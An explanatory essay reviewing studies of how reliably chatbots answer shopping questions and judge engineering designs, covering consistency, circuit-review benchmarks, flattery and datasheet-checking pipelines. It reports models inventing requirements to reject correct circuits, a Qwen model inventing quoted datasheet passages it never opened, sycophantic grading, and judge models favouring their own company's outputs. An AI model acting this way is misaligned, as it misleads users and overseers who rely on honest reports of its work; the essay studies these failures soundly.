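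In September 2026 Product.ai, a company that checks product claims, published a study of how consistent chatbots' shopping answers are. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 answers. On 86 percent of the questions it found a repeatable factual conflict, meaning that the answers contradicted each other on a checkable detail. For questions comparing two products, the figure was 97 percent.

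Cawley (2026) reported this in *Study*, a Tech.co article whose headline was that AI shopping assistants are wrong 86 percent of the time. But one differing answer is enough to create a conflict, so conflicts can be much more common than wrong answers. Suppose each question depends on a single fact and each of the eight versions independently gets it right 78 percent of the time. All eight are then right on only 0.78⁸, or 14 percent, of the questions. The other 86 percent produce a conflict, although only 22 percent of the answers are wrong. The study's price check also suggests an error rate well below 86 percent. Of the 913 prices that Product.ai could verify, 85 percent matched the current listing. The rest were wrong by a median of $300, which is still a serious error.

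Product.ai sells the kind of checking that its study suggests is needed, so it had a reason to count conflicts generously. That motive makes it harder to explain the differences between services. Costly errors ranged from 14 percent for the paid version of Perplexity to 56 percent for the free version of Gemini, and were 44 percent for the free version of Claude and 21 percent for the paid one. The free version of Gemini also contradicted itself 29 percent of the time. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Visa test in which shopping agents failed in nearly half of the attempts. The test measured whether agents could carry out tasks such as buying a television, so it doesn't show how often they picked a poor one.

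Chatbots' recommendations vary even more than their factual answers. Rand Fishkin, a marketing researcher, repeatedly asked chatbots for lists of brands. MediaPost reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI had less than a 1 in 100 chance of giving the same list twice, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it in the same order. But identical lists are a very strict test. If a chatbot picks five headphone brands at random from eight good ones, there are 56 possible lists, so two answers match less than 2 percent of the time even though every brand is good. That seems to be roughly what happened. Search Engine Land notes that Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser appeared in most of the headphone answers, and that the brands changed with the intended use, such as gaming or podcasting.

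How often different models agree also depends on how strictly agreement is defined. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, Manic (2026) had three Claude models pick from the same 20 products 1,980 times in all, and each model had a different favourite. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* reports that when one agent chose a product in a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, at least one other agent also chose it 73 percent of the time. These findings can both be true if the models share a shortlist but favour different products on it. A buyer can therefore rely more on a chatbot's shortlist than on its first choice, and the order of the list means very little.

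Problems with one right answer can show how much of a model's inconsistency is error, and the amount varies between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 25 such engineering problems, which two OpenAI models each attempted several times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs, although a single run hadn't clearly separated the two models. Astra's result shows that language models aren't inherently inconsistent, at least when the problem is fully stated. A request for a recommendation usually leaves out how much each factor matters, and a model that assumes different priorities each time will give different answers without making any error in its reasoning.

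### Experts and shoppers are inconsistent too

Defenders of chatbots can reply that people do no better. Goldberg's psychologists disagreed with one another, and so did the professionals who scored materials. Two engineers asked about the battery sensor might well pick different regulators, but their disagreement wouldn't show that engineers can't choose regulators.

Inconsistent recommendations matter little when the options are close. With price weighted at 46 percent, the TPS7A02 and the MCP1700 have almost the same total, so either would suit a designer with those priorities about equally well. The effect of irrelevant reviews is more serious because they pushed models toward products that failed a stated requirement. Competent engineers may disagree about the best regulator, but they should all reject one that can't run on the batteries.

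People also seem harder to sway than agents. When researchers made the same changes to order, price, ratings and wording for human shoppers, the humans' choices moved far less than the agents', according to the MIT Media Lab. Reacting less to order and wording is better, but a shopper who barely reacts to a price change is not obviously choosing better, so some of the difference may be to the agents' credit.

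A bias is more serious in a popular chatbot than in one engineer, because the chatbot passes it on to everyone who asks. An engineer who unreasonably favors one manufacturer affects only a few designs a year, and a colleague with different habits may object. Asking the chatbot again won't reveal the bias, because it affects the answer every time. Asking another company's model, with the candidates in a different order, is more likely to reveal it. If the answer changes, the buyer still has to find out whether the options are nearly tied, the question didn't specify how much each criterion matters, or something irrelevant affected the choice.

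## Whether a model judges a proposed design as experts do

Design evaluation means judging whether a design meets its requirements, or how good it is, before anyone builds it. A chatbot does this when it says whether a circuit that exists only as a drawing will work. Such a circuit has no datasheet, unlike the regulators someone might choose between. Some of these judgements are matters of opinion, such as how creative a concept is, so researchers can only compare the model's opinion with experts' opinions. Others have a definite answer that a simulation can supply.

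### Rating sketches

*AI Judges in Design*, by Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, tested models on early sketches of household products. Two experts had scored 934 sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. Experts in this study had a graduate degree or had taken graduate courses in a field related to engineering design. Three novices scored the same sketches after learning the scales from examples that experts picked. Three other experts had scored a separate set of 143 smartphone holder sketches for uniqueness and "technical goodness", meaning how well the design suits 3D printing.

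The models saw only nine designs with their scores before rating a new one. Edwards and colleagues chose nine that covered the whole scale and whose scores both experts agreed on. They tested GPT-4o and two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, o1 and o3. Without examples, GPT-4o rated creativity almost two points higher than the experts did. All three models are now old, so these results probably understate what a current model can do.

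Edwards and colleagues then used nine statistical tests to compare each model with each expert. Several of the tests measure agreement beyond chance. Two reviewers who each approve 80 percent of designs at random will agree on 68 percent of them, because both approve 64 percent and both reject 4 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, their agreement is 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. That fraction, 0.25, is called Cohen's kappa. Edwards and colleagues use a version in which a three-point disagreement counts for more than a one-point disagreement.

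Another test uses the mean error, the average distance between two raters' scores. The two experts' creativity scores differed by 1.26 points on average. A small mean error can be misleading, because a rater who gives every sketch a 3 or a 4 is never far from anyone else's scores but doesn't separate good sketches from bad ones.

Researchers can also use an equivalence test to compare a model's ratings with an expert's. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference, and it may find none simply because the sample is small. In an equivalence test, the researchers decide how large a difference they can tolerate, and a rater passes only if the data show that the average difference is smaller. Edwards and colleagues tolerated one point. Because the test uses the average difference, a model can pass while disagreeing with the expert about individual sketches. If an expert gives two sketches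 a 2 and a 5, and a model gives them a 5 and a 2, the average difference is zero.

On most of the tests, a rater passed if its figure came within 20 percent of the figure for the two experts compared with each other. The table gives the number of tests passed, averaged over three runs.

| Quality | o3, against one expert | o3, against the other | Other people, against the same two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
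| Creativity | 4 | 7 | Novices: 3 to 4, and 4 to 5 |
| Uniqueness of frothers | 7.67 | 7 | Novices: 5 to 9, and 3 to 9 |
| Drawing quality | 4.33 | 8.67 | Novices: 2 to 5, and 8 |
| Usefulness | 3.67 | 1.67 | Novices: 1 to 3.33, and 1 to 2 |
| Uniqueness of phone holders | 3.33 | 8.33 | Third expert: 7.67, and 9 |
| Technical goodness | 5 | 7.33 | Third expert: 9, and 9 |

### What the scores depend on

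The two experts barely agreed with each other about creativity, with a kappa of 0.24. The best result came from o3, which reached the same kappa with one of the experts in the first run. Its mean error of 1.08 was smaller than the error between the two experts. With the other expert, o3 reached a kappa of only 0.15.

The experts agreed with each other most on usefulness, and o3 did worst on that quality. The scoring partly explains this, because the pass mark rises with the experts' agreement. A kappa of 0.19 was enough to pass on creativity, so a model could agree with the experts equally well on both qualities and pass only on creativity. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge this, but also suggest that experts judge usefulness by rules of thumb that nine examples can't convey. The novices' low scores on usefulness fit either explanation.

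Some of the tests are also very easy to pass. One novice's creativity scores agreed with the first expert's slightly less than expected by chance (kappa of −0.06), yet the novice passed four of the nine tests, including the equivalence test. Against the same expert, o3 also passed four. Four passes are therefore almost no evidence of expert judgement, though seven or eight are harder to get by luck.

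The phone holder ratings show why a third expert is useful. In the first run, o3 agreed with the second expert on uniqueness more closely (kappa 0.55) than the first expert did (0.42), but less closely than the third expert did (0.66). The first expert scored uniqueness lower than the other two, which made the agreement between the first two experts an easy standard for the model to beat.

Technical goodness depends on what a manufacturing process can do, so it is closest to what people ask a chatbot about a real design. The third expert passed every test in every run, and no model came close to that when compared with both of the other experts.

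For *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) worked with experienced project managers at Fujitsu to divide the review of a design document into 11 checks. They thought a junior engineer could do five of them, including checks for ambiguous wording and for requirements missing from a later document. In their view, three needed an experienced engineer, including the check on whether a team could actually build and maintain the system, and the other three partly needed one. They considered general-purpose models suitable only for the work a junior engineer could do. They thought the models of the time lacked the necessary specialist knowledge, though newer models may have more of it.

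A model can be useful for sorting designs even if its ratings are imperfect. At $200 an hour and 15 seconds a sketch, an expert would charge about $833 to rate 1,000 sketches. Edwards and colleagues calculate that having an expert rate nine and o1 rate the rest would cost about $181 in total. If experts then look only at the top of the list, it matters little that the model's scores are a point too high. But a good ranking doesn't help someone who asks about a single design, and an error of a point or more could make a mediocre design look good.

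### Code that is right or wrong

Digital chip designers describe a circuit in code, and a simulator can run that code to check whether it meets the specification. The result is a firmer standard for checking a model's verdict than an expert's opinion. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 114 small circuits, each with a written specification, a correct version and a faulty one. In 97 pairs, the fault was a mistake a language model had made when trying to write the circuit, and in the other 17 an engineer had inserted it. Mahmud simulated every version to confirm which ones were correct.

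Twelve models then reviewed the circuits. Each model saw the specification and one version at a time, couldn't run anything, and had to say whether the code was correct. Passing a faulty design was a false acceptance, and faulting a correct one was a false rejection. Here are six of the 12 models.

| Model | Correct verdicts | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
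| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faults. Their false rejection rates ranged from 2 to 59 percent, and in total the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed a fault 59 times. GPT-4.1's low rate of missed faults is no sign of skill, because a model could miss no faults by rejecting all code. The 12 didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on the physics problems, so the best current reviewers may be better.

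Mahmud read the false rejections and found that models often invented requirements. They faulted a circuit for responding a step too late or for the way it reset, when the specification covered neither. They also misapplied the rules of the language. Gemini 3.8 Flash, reporting 98 percent confidence, rejected a correct multiplier, claiming that the code would cut a result to four bits, although the language keeps all eight. Some models rejected legal code because it used newer syntax.

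In ordinary advice, a chatbot can be right to add a requirement. If it reviews the battery sensor and points out that the owner could put the batteries in backwards, it may have found an omission in the requirements. It makes a mistake if it says that the design fails a requirement nobody set. A user can tell the difference by asking which line of the specification the design breaks.

The circuits were short (6 to 134 lines), and most came from a public test whose solutions may have been in the models' training text. Models did worse on the newer circuits, though those were also longer. Error rates for a complete chip could be quite different.

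Whether a model catches a fault also depends on the kind of fault. Testers often plant a simple one in correct code, for instance by swapping one operator for another. On the 42 circuits for which Mahmud had both real and planted faults, the models missed 5.6 percent of the real ones and 1.8 percent of the planted ones. Unlike a planted fault, which changes one visible symbol, a real fault sits in code that a person or model wrote to look right. Slipping a mistake into a good design is a natural way to follow PEGNL's advice to find out where a tool fails, but an engineer who tests a chatbot this way will probably overestimate it.

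### When most designs are sound

Half of the circuits in Mahmud's test were faulty. A competent team produces a much smaller share of faulty designs, so at the same error rates, more of the designs a model flags as faulty would actually be sound.

Suppose a team submits 1,000 designs, of which 100 are faulty. With GPT-5.4's error rates, the reviewer flags about 96 of the faulty designs. It also flags 28.9 percent of the 900 correct ones, which is 260. Only 96 of its 356 alarms are right, or about 27 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 misses the same share of faults but flags only 16 correct designs, so about 86 percent of its alarms are right. In general, if f is the share of designs that are faulty, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate:

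share of alarms that are right = f(1 − a) / (f(1 − a) + (1 − f)r)

| Share of designs that are faulty | Alarms that are right, GPT-5.4 | Alarms that are right, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 86% |
| 1% | 3% | 35% |

The figures for Haiku are less certain than they look, because its false rejection rate is based on only two errors in 114. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent. If it were, and a tenth of the designs were faulty, only about 64 percent of Haiku's rejections would be right.

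GPT-5.4's approvals are more informative than its objections. It would approve about 643 of the 1,000 designs, and only three or four of those would be faulty, or about 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 10 before the review. A designer with a reviewer like this could reasonably treat an approval as evidence that the design meets the written requirements, and an objection as a reason to look again. An approval doesn't cover requirements that the designer forgot to write down.

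False alarms take up an engineer's time even when nobody believes them, because each one has to be dismissed. They may do more harm when the designer believes them. A hobbyist who can't judge the objection may change a correct circuit until the chatbot no longer flags a problem, and introduce a real fault by doing so.

### Reasons before verdicts

In Mahmud's standard set-up, the model had to give its verdict and then a short reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't change it. For example, Gemma 4 approved a circuit that should have signalled when two inputs matched, then explained that the circuit signalled when they differed and concluded that the code was faulty. Mahmud found 15 such self-contradictory answers. When the model had to reason first, it gave the correct verdict in all 15 cases.

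GPT-4.1 went from 70 to 86 percent correct when it was asked to give its reasoning before its verdict and to trace the circuit step by step. These changes made little difference to models that already reason at length. For the three models that gained most, the two changes together added 13 points on average, and Mahmud also tested each one separately. Putting the reasoning first added about 8 points. The instruction to trace the circuit, with the verdict still first, lowered scores by about 1 point, although the answers were three times as long.

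Higher accuracy can still leave a team worse off. For GPT-4.1 mini, the change reduced false rejections from 53.5 to 18.4 percent but raised false acceptances from 2.6 to 14 percent. If 100 of 1,000 designs are faulty, that means 316 fewer false rejections and about 11 more false acceptances, or 28 false rejections avoided for each extra fault missed. If an engineer on $90 an hour needs an hour to dismiss each false rejection, the team saves about $2,500 per extra missed fault. That saving is worthwhile if a simulation will catch the fault the next day, but not if the fault leads to a new circuit board at $44,000.

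When Mahmud had three models answer every question five times and took the majority verdict, their accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4's majority verdict was wrong on 38 circuits, and on 28 of those all five answers were wrong. The model had misunderstood something in the same way each time, like the models that kept inventing the same software package.

Different models make more varied mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 versions, and 217 of those verdicts were right. A team could accept the shared verdicts and simulate the other nine versions. But this pair looks good partly because it was picked with both models' results already known. When Mahmud chose groups of three models without that knowledge, the majority verdict was no more accurate than the best single model.

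### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A model that correctly calls a circuit faulty may still name the wrong fault. Mahmud checked the explanations in all 1,309 cases where a faulty circuit was correctly identified. Two language models compared each explanation with the real fault, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models labelled false. About 94 percent of the explanations named the real fault.

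Llama 3.3, the weakest reviewer, did much worse, flagging 74 percent of the faulty circuits but giving the right reason for only 41 percent. Stronger models also gave wrong reasons. One circuit could reset at any moment, although the specification required everything to happen on a clock tick. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the circuit faulty, but they objected to a legal statement elsewhere and never mentioned the reset. A designer who followed their advice would rewrite the legal statement, leave the reset as it was, and believe the circuit was fixed.

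Both language models that compared the explanations rated those from their own company's models higher, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A designer who uses one chatbot to write a circuit and another to check it should therefore probably choose chatbots from different companies.

### Siding with the majority

Researchers who search for new materials often look for a flat band, which is a nearly level line on a diagram of the energies that electrons can have in a crystal. A flat band in the right place suggests that the material may show unusual magnetism or superconductivity. Scientists recognise flat bands by eye but have no agreed formula for scoring them. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) showed ten researchers the same 200 pairs of materials and asked which material in each pair had the flatter band. They also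 put every pair to GPT-5.4 twice, once in each order, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of the experts on 138 of 172 usable comparisons, or 80 percent. On average, pairs of experts agreed on 86.5 percent of the 200 comparisons. The gap between the model and an expert is larger than the 6.5-point difference between these figures.

The 80 percent compares the model with a majority, while the 86.5 percent compares one person with another. A majority is steadier than any of its members, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose every expert gives the common answer with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree when both give it or neither does, which has a probability of q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 86.5 percent, q has to be about 93 percent. So a typical expert would side with the majority about 93 percent of the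 time, and that is the figure to set against the model's 80. (Real comparisons differ in difficulty and the experts could also call a tie, so 93 is only a rough estimate.)

The selection of the 172 comparisons also favours the model, because it leaves out every pair for which GPT-5.4 did not pick the same material in both orders. The experts had a clear majority on at least 193 pairs, so at least 21 were left out. If we count those against the model, it agreed with the majority on at most 138 of 193, or about 72 percent.

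Still, GPT-5.4 picked up something that the researchers' own formula missed. The formula measures how much a band's energy varies, and its results differed from the experts' majority on 32 pairs. Okabe and colleagues argue that expert error doesn't fully account for these differences, because the experts departed from the formula in the same direction more often than chance and the difficulty of the pairs would explain. GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer on 27 of those pairs, and 25 of those answers matched the experts' majority. This is evidence that a model can share a judgement nobody has written down, at least for a pattern people can see in a picture.

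### Leniency and flattery

Many people who ask a chatbot about a design created it themselves and may hope for praise. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Flattery would be a serious problem in design evaluation because the weakest designs would not get the criticism they need.

Edwards and colleagues found that o3 rated creativity and usefulness higher than both experts did in every run. They hypothesise that models may have a "flattery bias" on qualities that sound like compliments, but their own data give reasons to doubt this. o3 rated the frothers' uniqueness lower than the experts did, though most designers would like to hear that their sketch was unique. The novices also rated usefulness too highly, and most of them did the same for creativity. Neither the novices nor o3 had anyone to please, because nobody had presented a sketch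 as their own. Their high scores suggest that people and models without an expert's experience overlook problems that experts notice.

The way a model is asked to grade can also make it more lenient. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro marked another model's solutions to engineering problems. Its marks averaged 8.0 out of 10 when it marked each solution as a whole, but below 4 in every subject when it separately marked eight stages, such as the assumptions, the choice of equation and the algebra.

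Part of that drop occurs because Wasiq and colleagues reduce the mark for each stage if the stages it depends on were poor. Their scheme has branches, but if all eight stages formed a single chain and each earned 8 out of 10 on its own, the marks after the reductions would be 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, averaging 4.2. However, the lower marks seem closer to what a human marker would give. Engineering students, not practising engineers, marked the solutions by hand, and their marks differed from the staged marks by only 0.67 points on average.

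A model flatters, in the strict sense, when its verdict changes because of who owns the design. A researcher could measure this by giving a model the same correct and faulty designs twice, once without an owner and once with a remark such as "I designed this and I'm quite pleased with it". The researcher would have to report both false acceptances (faulty designs approved) and false rejections (correct designs rejected). If, for example, the remark raised GPT-5.4's false acceptances from 3.5 to 20 percent and lowered its false rejections from 28.9 to 10 percent, its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty designs would rise slightly, from 84 to 85 percent, even though it would approve almost six times as many faulty designs.

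Mahmud's error rates don't show how a chatbot would respond to a designer who is proud of their work. The models in that test were instructed not to assume that code was correct just because it was valid, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. An ordinary user gives no such warning and may encourage the chatbot to approve the design. Someone who wants an honest verdict can describe the design as a colleague's, or ask in a new conversation without mentioning an owner. Since the circuit is the same, it can't be the reason for any change in the answer.

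### What agreement leaves open

Suppose experts judge 80 percent of designs correctly, and a model gives the same yes-or-no verdict as they do 80 percent of the time. The model's accuracy could then be anywhere from 60 percent, if it disagrees with the experts only where they are right, to 100 percent, if it disagrees only where they are wrong. At 60 percent, it repeats all the experts' mistakes and adds its own. A study that measures only agreement can't distinguish these cases.

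Goldberg could show that formulas beat the psychologists they copied only because he also had the patients' diagnoses. Without those, each formula would have seemed slightly worse than the psychologist it copied. The milk frother sketches have no equivalent of a diagnosis. Edwards and colleagues compare ratings only with other ratings, so if o3 had noticed that a frother would leak and both experts had missed it, they would have counted that against the model.

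Simulation is better evidence, but it can also be wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and removed six because their "faulty" versions worked properly and had failed the simulation only because of how the simulator handles timing. Those six pairs had accounted for 59 of the 118 missed faults. In one of the remaining pairs, all 12 models rejected the official correct version. The specification supported their verdict, because that version gave the wrong output for one combination of inputs, an error the simulation hadn't caught. So 12 of the 325 false rejections were arguably right.

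The materials study has a similar limit. Okabe and colleagues point out that a flat band doesn't by itself establish how a material behaves, and nobody has yet made their new candidates in a laboratory. To judge whether chemists can make a given crystal at all, they could use a record of what people have already made. Given one crystal that somebody had made and one that existed only in calculations, a program trained on that record picked the real one 87 percent of the time. The usual rule, which favours the crystal with the more stable calculated structure, was right 74 percent of the time. Even this record is an imperfect standard, since a crystal may be missing from it only because nobody has tried to make it.

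The problem gets worse when a model's judgement guides the design. In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) built a system in which one model adjusts the settings of a program that shapes a part to be as stiff as possible for the amount of material it uses. The designer asked for a phone stand with branches like a tree's, and a second model scored each version from 1 to 5 for how well it branched. In one run, the first model made two good changes and one bad one, which was to raise a setting that thickens the branches. The score went up, so the model treated all three changes as improvements and kept raising the thickness setting, reversing course only when the scores fell.

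In another run, the system reduced the material from 15 percent of the available space at the start to 2 percent in the final version. The judge scored this version lower than the two before it, but Stewart and colleagues disagreed because they thought it still branched as the designer wanted. Neither opinion was about whether the part could carry its load, which someone would have to test by loading it and measuring how far it moves. A part with so much less material would normally bend more.

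The battery sensor needs the same kind of test, even if an expert and a chatbot both approve the TPS7A02 for it. Somebody has to build several boards, because some chips may be less accurate than others, then supply each board with 1.8 V, draw 10 mA and check that the output stays within 12 mV of 1.2 V.

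## Whether datasheets, explicit criteria and computed checks remove the errors

Building test boards for every candidate part would take too long, so designers have to settle most questions on paper first. People who trust procedures think a language model can help with this, provided each step leaves something a person can inspect. Pandey and Mody (2026), writing in *AI in Manufacturing* about software that looks for overpriced parts, conclude that trust is "an engineering property of the workflow built around the model", not a property of the model itself.

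A chatbot can also write out its reasoning on request, but Qiao and Dick don't think that is enough, because the explanation is more text from the same model and the answer may not depend on it. In a staged procedure, each step works from the stored result of the previous step, so anyone who finds a wrong figure there knows the procedure used it. Qiao and Dick built such a procedure for circuit boards, called DEVICES. It checks whether the parts can work together before anyone has drawn the circuit, using the datasheets and a plain description of what connects to what.

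### From a description to a script

One of their designs is a solar-powered sensor. A solar panel feeds an AP2114 voltage regulator, which supplies 3.3 V to an ESP32 microcontroller and two sensors.

The model first turns the description into a graph that maps the devices and any power supply, data connection or physical environment they share. Ordinary software checks that the graph is complete enough to use. DEVICES then selects a set of written criteria for each shared item. Each criterion lists the specifications to look up, the comparison to make and what to do if a datasheet omits a value. For example, when two chips exchange data, the lowest voltage the sender may produce for a "1" must be at least the lowest voltage the receiver is sure to accept as a "1".

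Next, the model searches for only those specifications in a database that an earlier program extracted from the datasheets. It receives at most 20 candidates at a time and selects the relevant ones by identification number. It never retypes a value, because models sometimes change figures when they copy them. The software also hides values that belong to other versions of a part, so a check on the 1.2 V version of the TPS7A02 should not use the 3.3 V version's dropout voltage of 270 mV.

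Finally, the model writes a short program for each shared item, and a computer runs it. The model doesn't do the arithmetic itself.

Here is a power check with round numbers for illustration. Suppose the ESP32 draws up to 500 mA and the two sensors together up to 50 mA. At 3.3 V, that is 0.55 A × 3.3 V, or about 1.8 W. A regulator with a guaranteed output of 1 A can deliver 3.3 W, so it passes. The panel has to supply more than 1.8 W, because the regulator turns the excess voltage into heat:

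power needed from the panel = regulator's own consumption + power drawn by the loads / efficiency

The efficiency of this kind of regulator is roughly its output voltage divided by its input voltage. With a 5 V panel, that is 3.3/5, or 66 percent, so the panel must supply about 2.75 W plus the small amount the regulator itself uses. A 2 W panel therefore fails, even though the regulator passed. DEVICES works up from the loads in this way and sends each total to the next program.

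The check assumes that everything draws its peak power at once. If the ESP32 transmits only while the sensors are asleep, the real peak is about 2.5 W, and a 2.6 W panel would fail the check but still run the sensor. Qiao and Dick accept such false rejections to keep the estimate cautious.

### What the documents, the criteria and the selection each add

Qiao and Dick tested three ways of using the same documents on seven designs, with 34 datasheets and 1,210 pages between them.

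| What the model received | Checks done correctly |
|---|---|
| All the datasheets and a plain question | 14.9% |
| All the datasheets and the written criteria | 62.7% |
| Only the specifications each check needs, with its criteria (DEVICES) | 97.5% |

A right conclusion counted as an error if the model reached it from a wrong specification or by a wrong procedure, so the 14.9 percent is not the share of right conclusions. For example, a model that skips most of the checks and approves a board whose parts are all compatible gives the right verdict but gets a very low score.

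The model's answers to the plain question were also marked on criteria it had never seen. An experienced engineer given the same question might also have lost marks for leaving out a check or doing it another way, but Qiao and Dick didn't test any engineers. Much of the rise from 14.9 to 62.7 percent therefore measures the benefit of telling the model what to check. That benefit still matters, because most people who upload a datasheet ask a plain question.

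The model did not use a specification from outside the documents in any of the three set-ups. Supplying the datasheets therefore eliminated invented specifications in this test, even where the score was 14.9 percent. The main problem there was that the model left out requirements, and different ones each time it ran.

With the criteria, the model omitted less but sometimes combined values that don't belong together. In one check, it took a current limit from pins that tolerate 5 V and the voltage levels from pins that work at 3.3 V. A reader who looked up either figure would have found it in the datasheet. Qiao and Dick blame the length of the input. Five datasheets came to about 223,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, whereas DEVICES needed about 18,000 for the same design, spread over six requests.

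Computed checks don't explain the differences, because the model also wrote programs in the two simpler set-ups. A program can add up currents correctly and still give the wrong total if the currents entered are wrong.

Qiao and Dick report a single accuracy figure for each set-up and don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so the errors in the remaining 2.5 percent could be harmless or expensive. The model they name, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the strongest. They say it is unclear whether better models will stop omitting things, but they expect people to give those models larger systems to check. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a small board today needs DEVICES or just a newer chatbot.

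### Looking up one value or all of them

A chatbot does much better when the user asks for a specific value. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Ye and Lin, who work for the chipmaker Infineon, asked models for 25 such values from the datasheets of three components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 found all 25 in each of three rounds. The models had tools to search the document and open individual pages, but these tools made little difference. When Ye and Lin instead sent the whole datasheet at once, the verdict was the same in 68 of 75 comparisons across three models.

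Set beside the 14.9 percent, this suggests that current models can read a datasheet and that the harder part is knowing which rows to read. Someone choosing a regulator will get a more reliable answer by asking for the maximum dropout voltage of the 1.2 V version at 200 mA than by asking whether the chip will work. (A perfect score on 25 values doesn't mean the models never misread. Even if Ye and Lin had picked the rows at random, which they didn't, an error rate of up to 11 percent would be compatible with the result.)

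A model that has been given the datasheet may not open it. While preparing the test, Ye and Lin found that one model, from the Chinese Qwen family, was giving correct values without reading anything. Their software had forced every reply into a fixed format from the first word, which prevented the model from asking to see the document. The model filled in the form anyway and invented the passages it was supposed to quote. A test that compared only the values would have passed it, but Ye and Lin discovered the problem in the log of what the model had opened.

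They then wrote a detector that reads the log and flags any answer for which the model skipped the document or never ran a second lookup. It raised no false alarms on 207 sound answers and caught all 50 planted faults. But they had made those faults by removing the steps that the detector looks for, so it could hardly have missed them. It can't detect when a model opens the right page but reads the wrong row.

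Copying a datasheet accurately doesn't make its claims true. Ye and Lin tried to test the manufacturers' claims with laboratory equipment, but the equipment could check only two of the 37 they collected.

Collecting every specification is a bigger job than finding 25. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) describes the database behind DEVICES. Qiao and Dick cut 20 datasheets into short pieces, keeping each table whole, and had GPT-5.4 extract the specifications from one piece at a time. Each specification keeps a link to the piece it came from. They compared this method with asking the same model to extract the specifications from an entire datasheet at once.

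| | Piece by piece | In one go |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications that the source text supports | about 17,200 | about 2,100 |
| Share of extracted specifications with that support | 98.8% | 76.1% |
| Share of the other method's supported specifications fully covered | 83.6% | 10.5% |

The difference in quantity is too large to be an artifact of the scoring. The difference in support is less certain, because the two methods were tested differently. In the one-go version, the model had to quote its evidence word for word and failed if it didn't. In the other version, the software stored the whole piece of text as the evidence. Another language model then judged whether the evidence supported the specification.

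The comparison also can't detect a specification that both methods missed. At 98.8 percent, about 200 of the 17,400 specifications are unsupported. These are not marked, but a designer who doubts a figure can follow the link.

### Keeping recommendations to a list

Criteria can also limit which products a model may recommend. Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, tested this on a website that recommends software from a list of 82 tools for designing circuit boards, power supplies and transformers. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google different combinations of three aids: descriptions of relevant tools from the list, the list of names with an instruction to recommend nothing else, and a fixed answer format. The table shows the share of recommended tools that were not on the list.

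| Aids | Models of January 2026 | Models of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Descriptions | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Names and order | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Fixed format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Descriptions, names and order | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Menxhiqi and Marinova call an off-list recommendation a hallucination, which makes the first row look alarming. But when they looked up the 197 most common off-list names, which made up about three quarters of all the off-list mentions, they found no invented products at all. Some 59 percent of those mentions were real software such as Altium Designer and LTspice, 23 percent were slightly wrong names for tools on the list, and 18 percent were general labels such as "Practical Tips". With no aids, then, the models were mostly recommending well-known software that the website happened not to include. (Rarer names may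 include some inventions.)

The list works for a company that has approved certain programs and wants its engineers to use them, but it may not improve the advice. In one example, GPT-5.2 without any aids suggested Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro, three professional design programs. With all the aids, it suggested KiCad and two calculators. The second answer scored perfectly because all three of its tools are on the list, but the study didn't measure whether they suited the person asking.

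The fixed format on its own raised the number of errors counted. Menxhiqi and Marinova suspect that a compulsory field for a tool's name pushes the model to enter one, much as the Qwen model filled in Ye and Lin's form without reading the datasheet. They haven't yet tested a form that accepts "none". Part of the increase may also come from the counting, because their software finds names more easily in labelled fields than in ordinary text. In a sample of 25 free-text answers and 25 formatted ones, it missed 27 names in the free text and one in the formatted answers.

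Even with all three aids, about half of the answers named at least one tool that wasn't on the list, since a typical answer named between 7 and 19 tools and each was a chance for an error. Instructions make a model likely to follow the rule, whereas a program that deletes any name not among the 82 on the list would enforce it, apart from a few awkward spellings. Menxhiqi and Marinova chose instructions because deleting names can leave an answer so short that the model has to start again.

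### Designing a whole board

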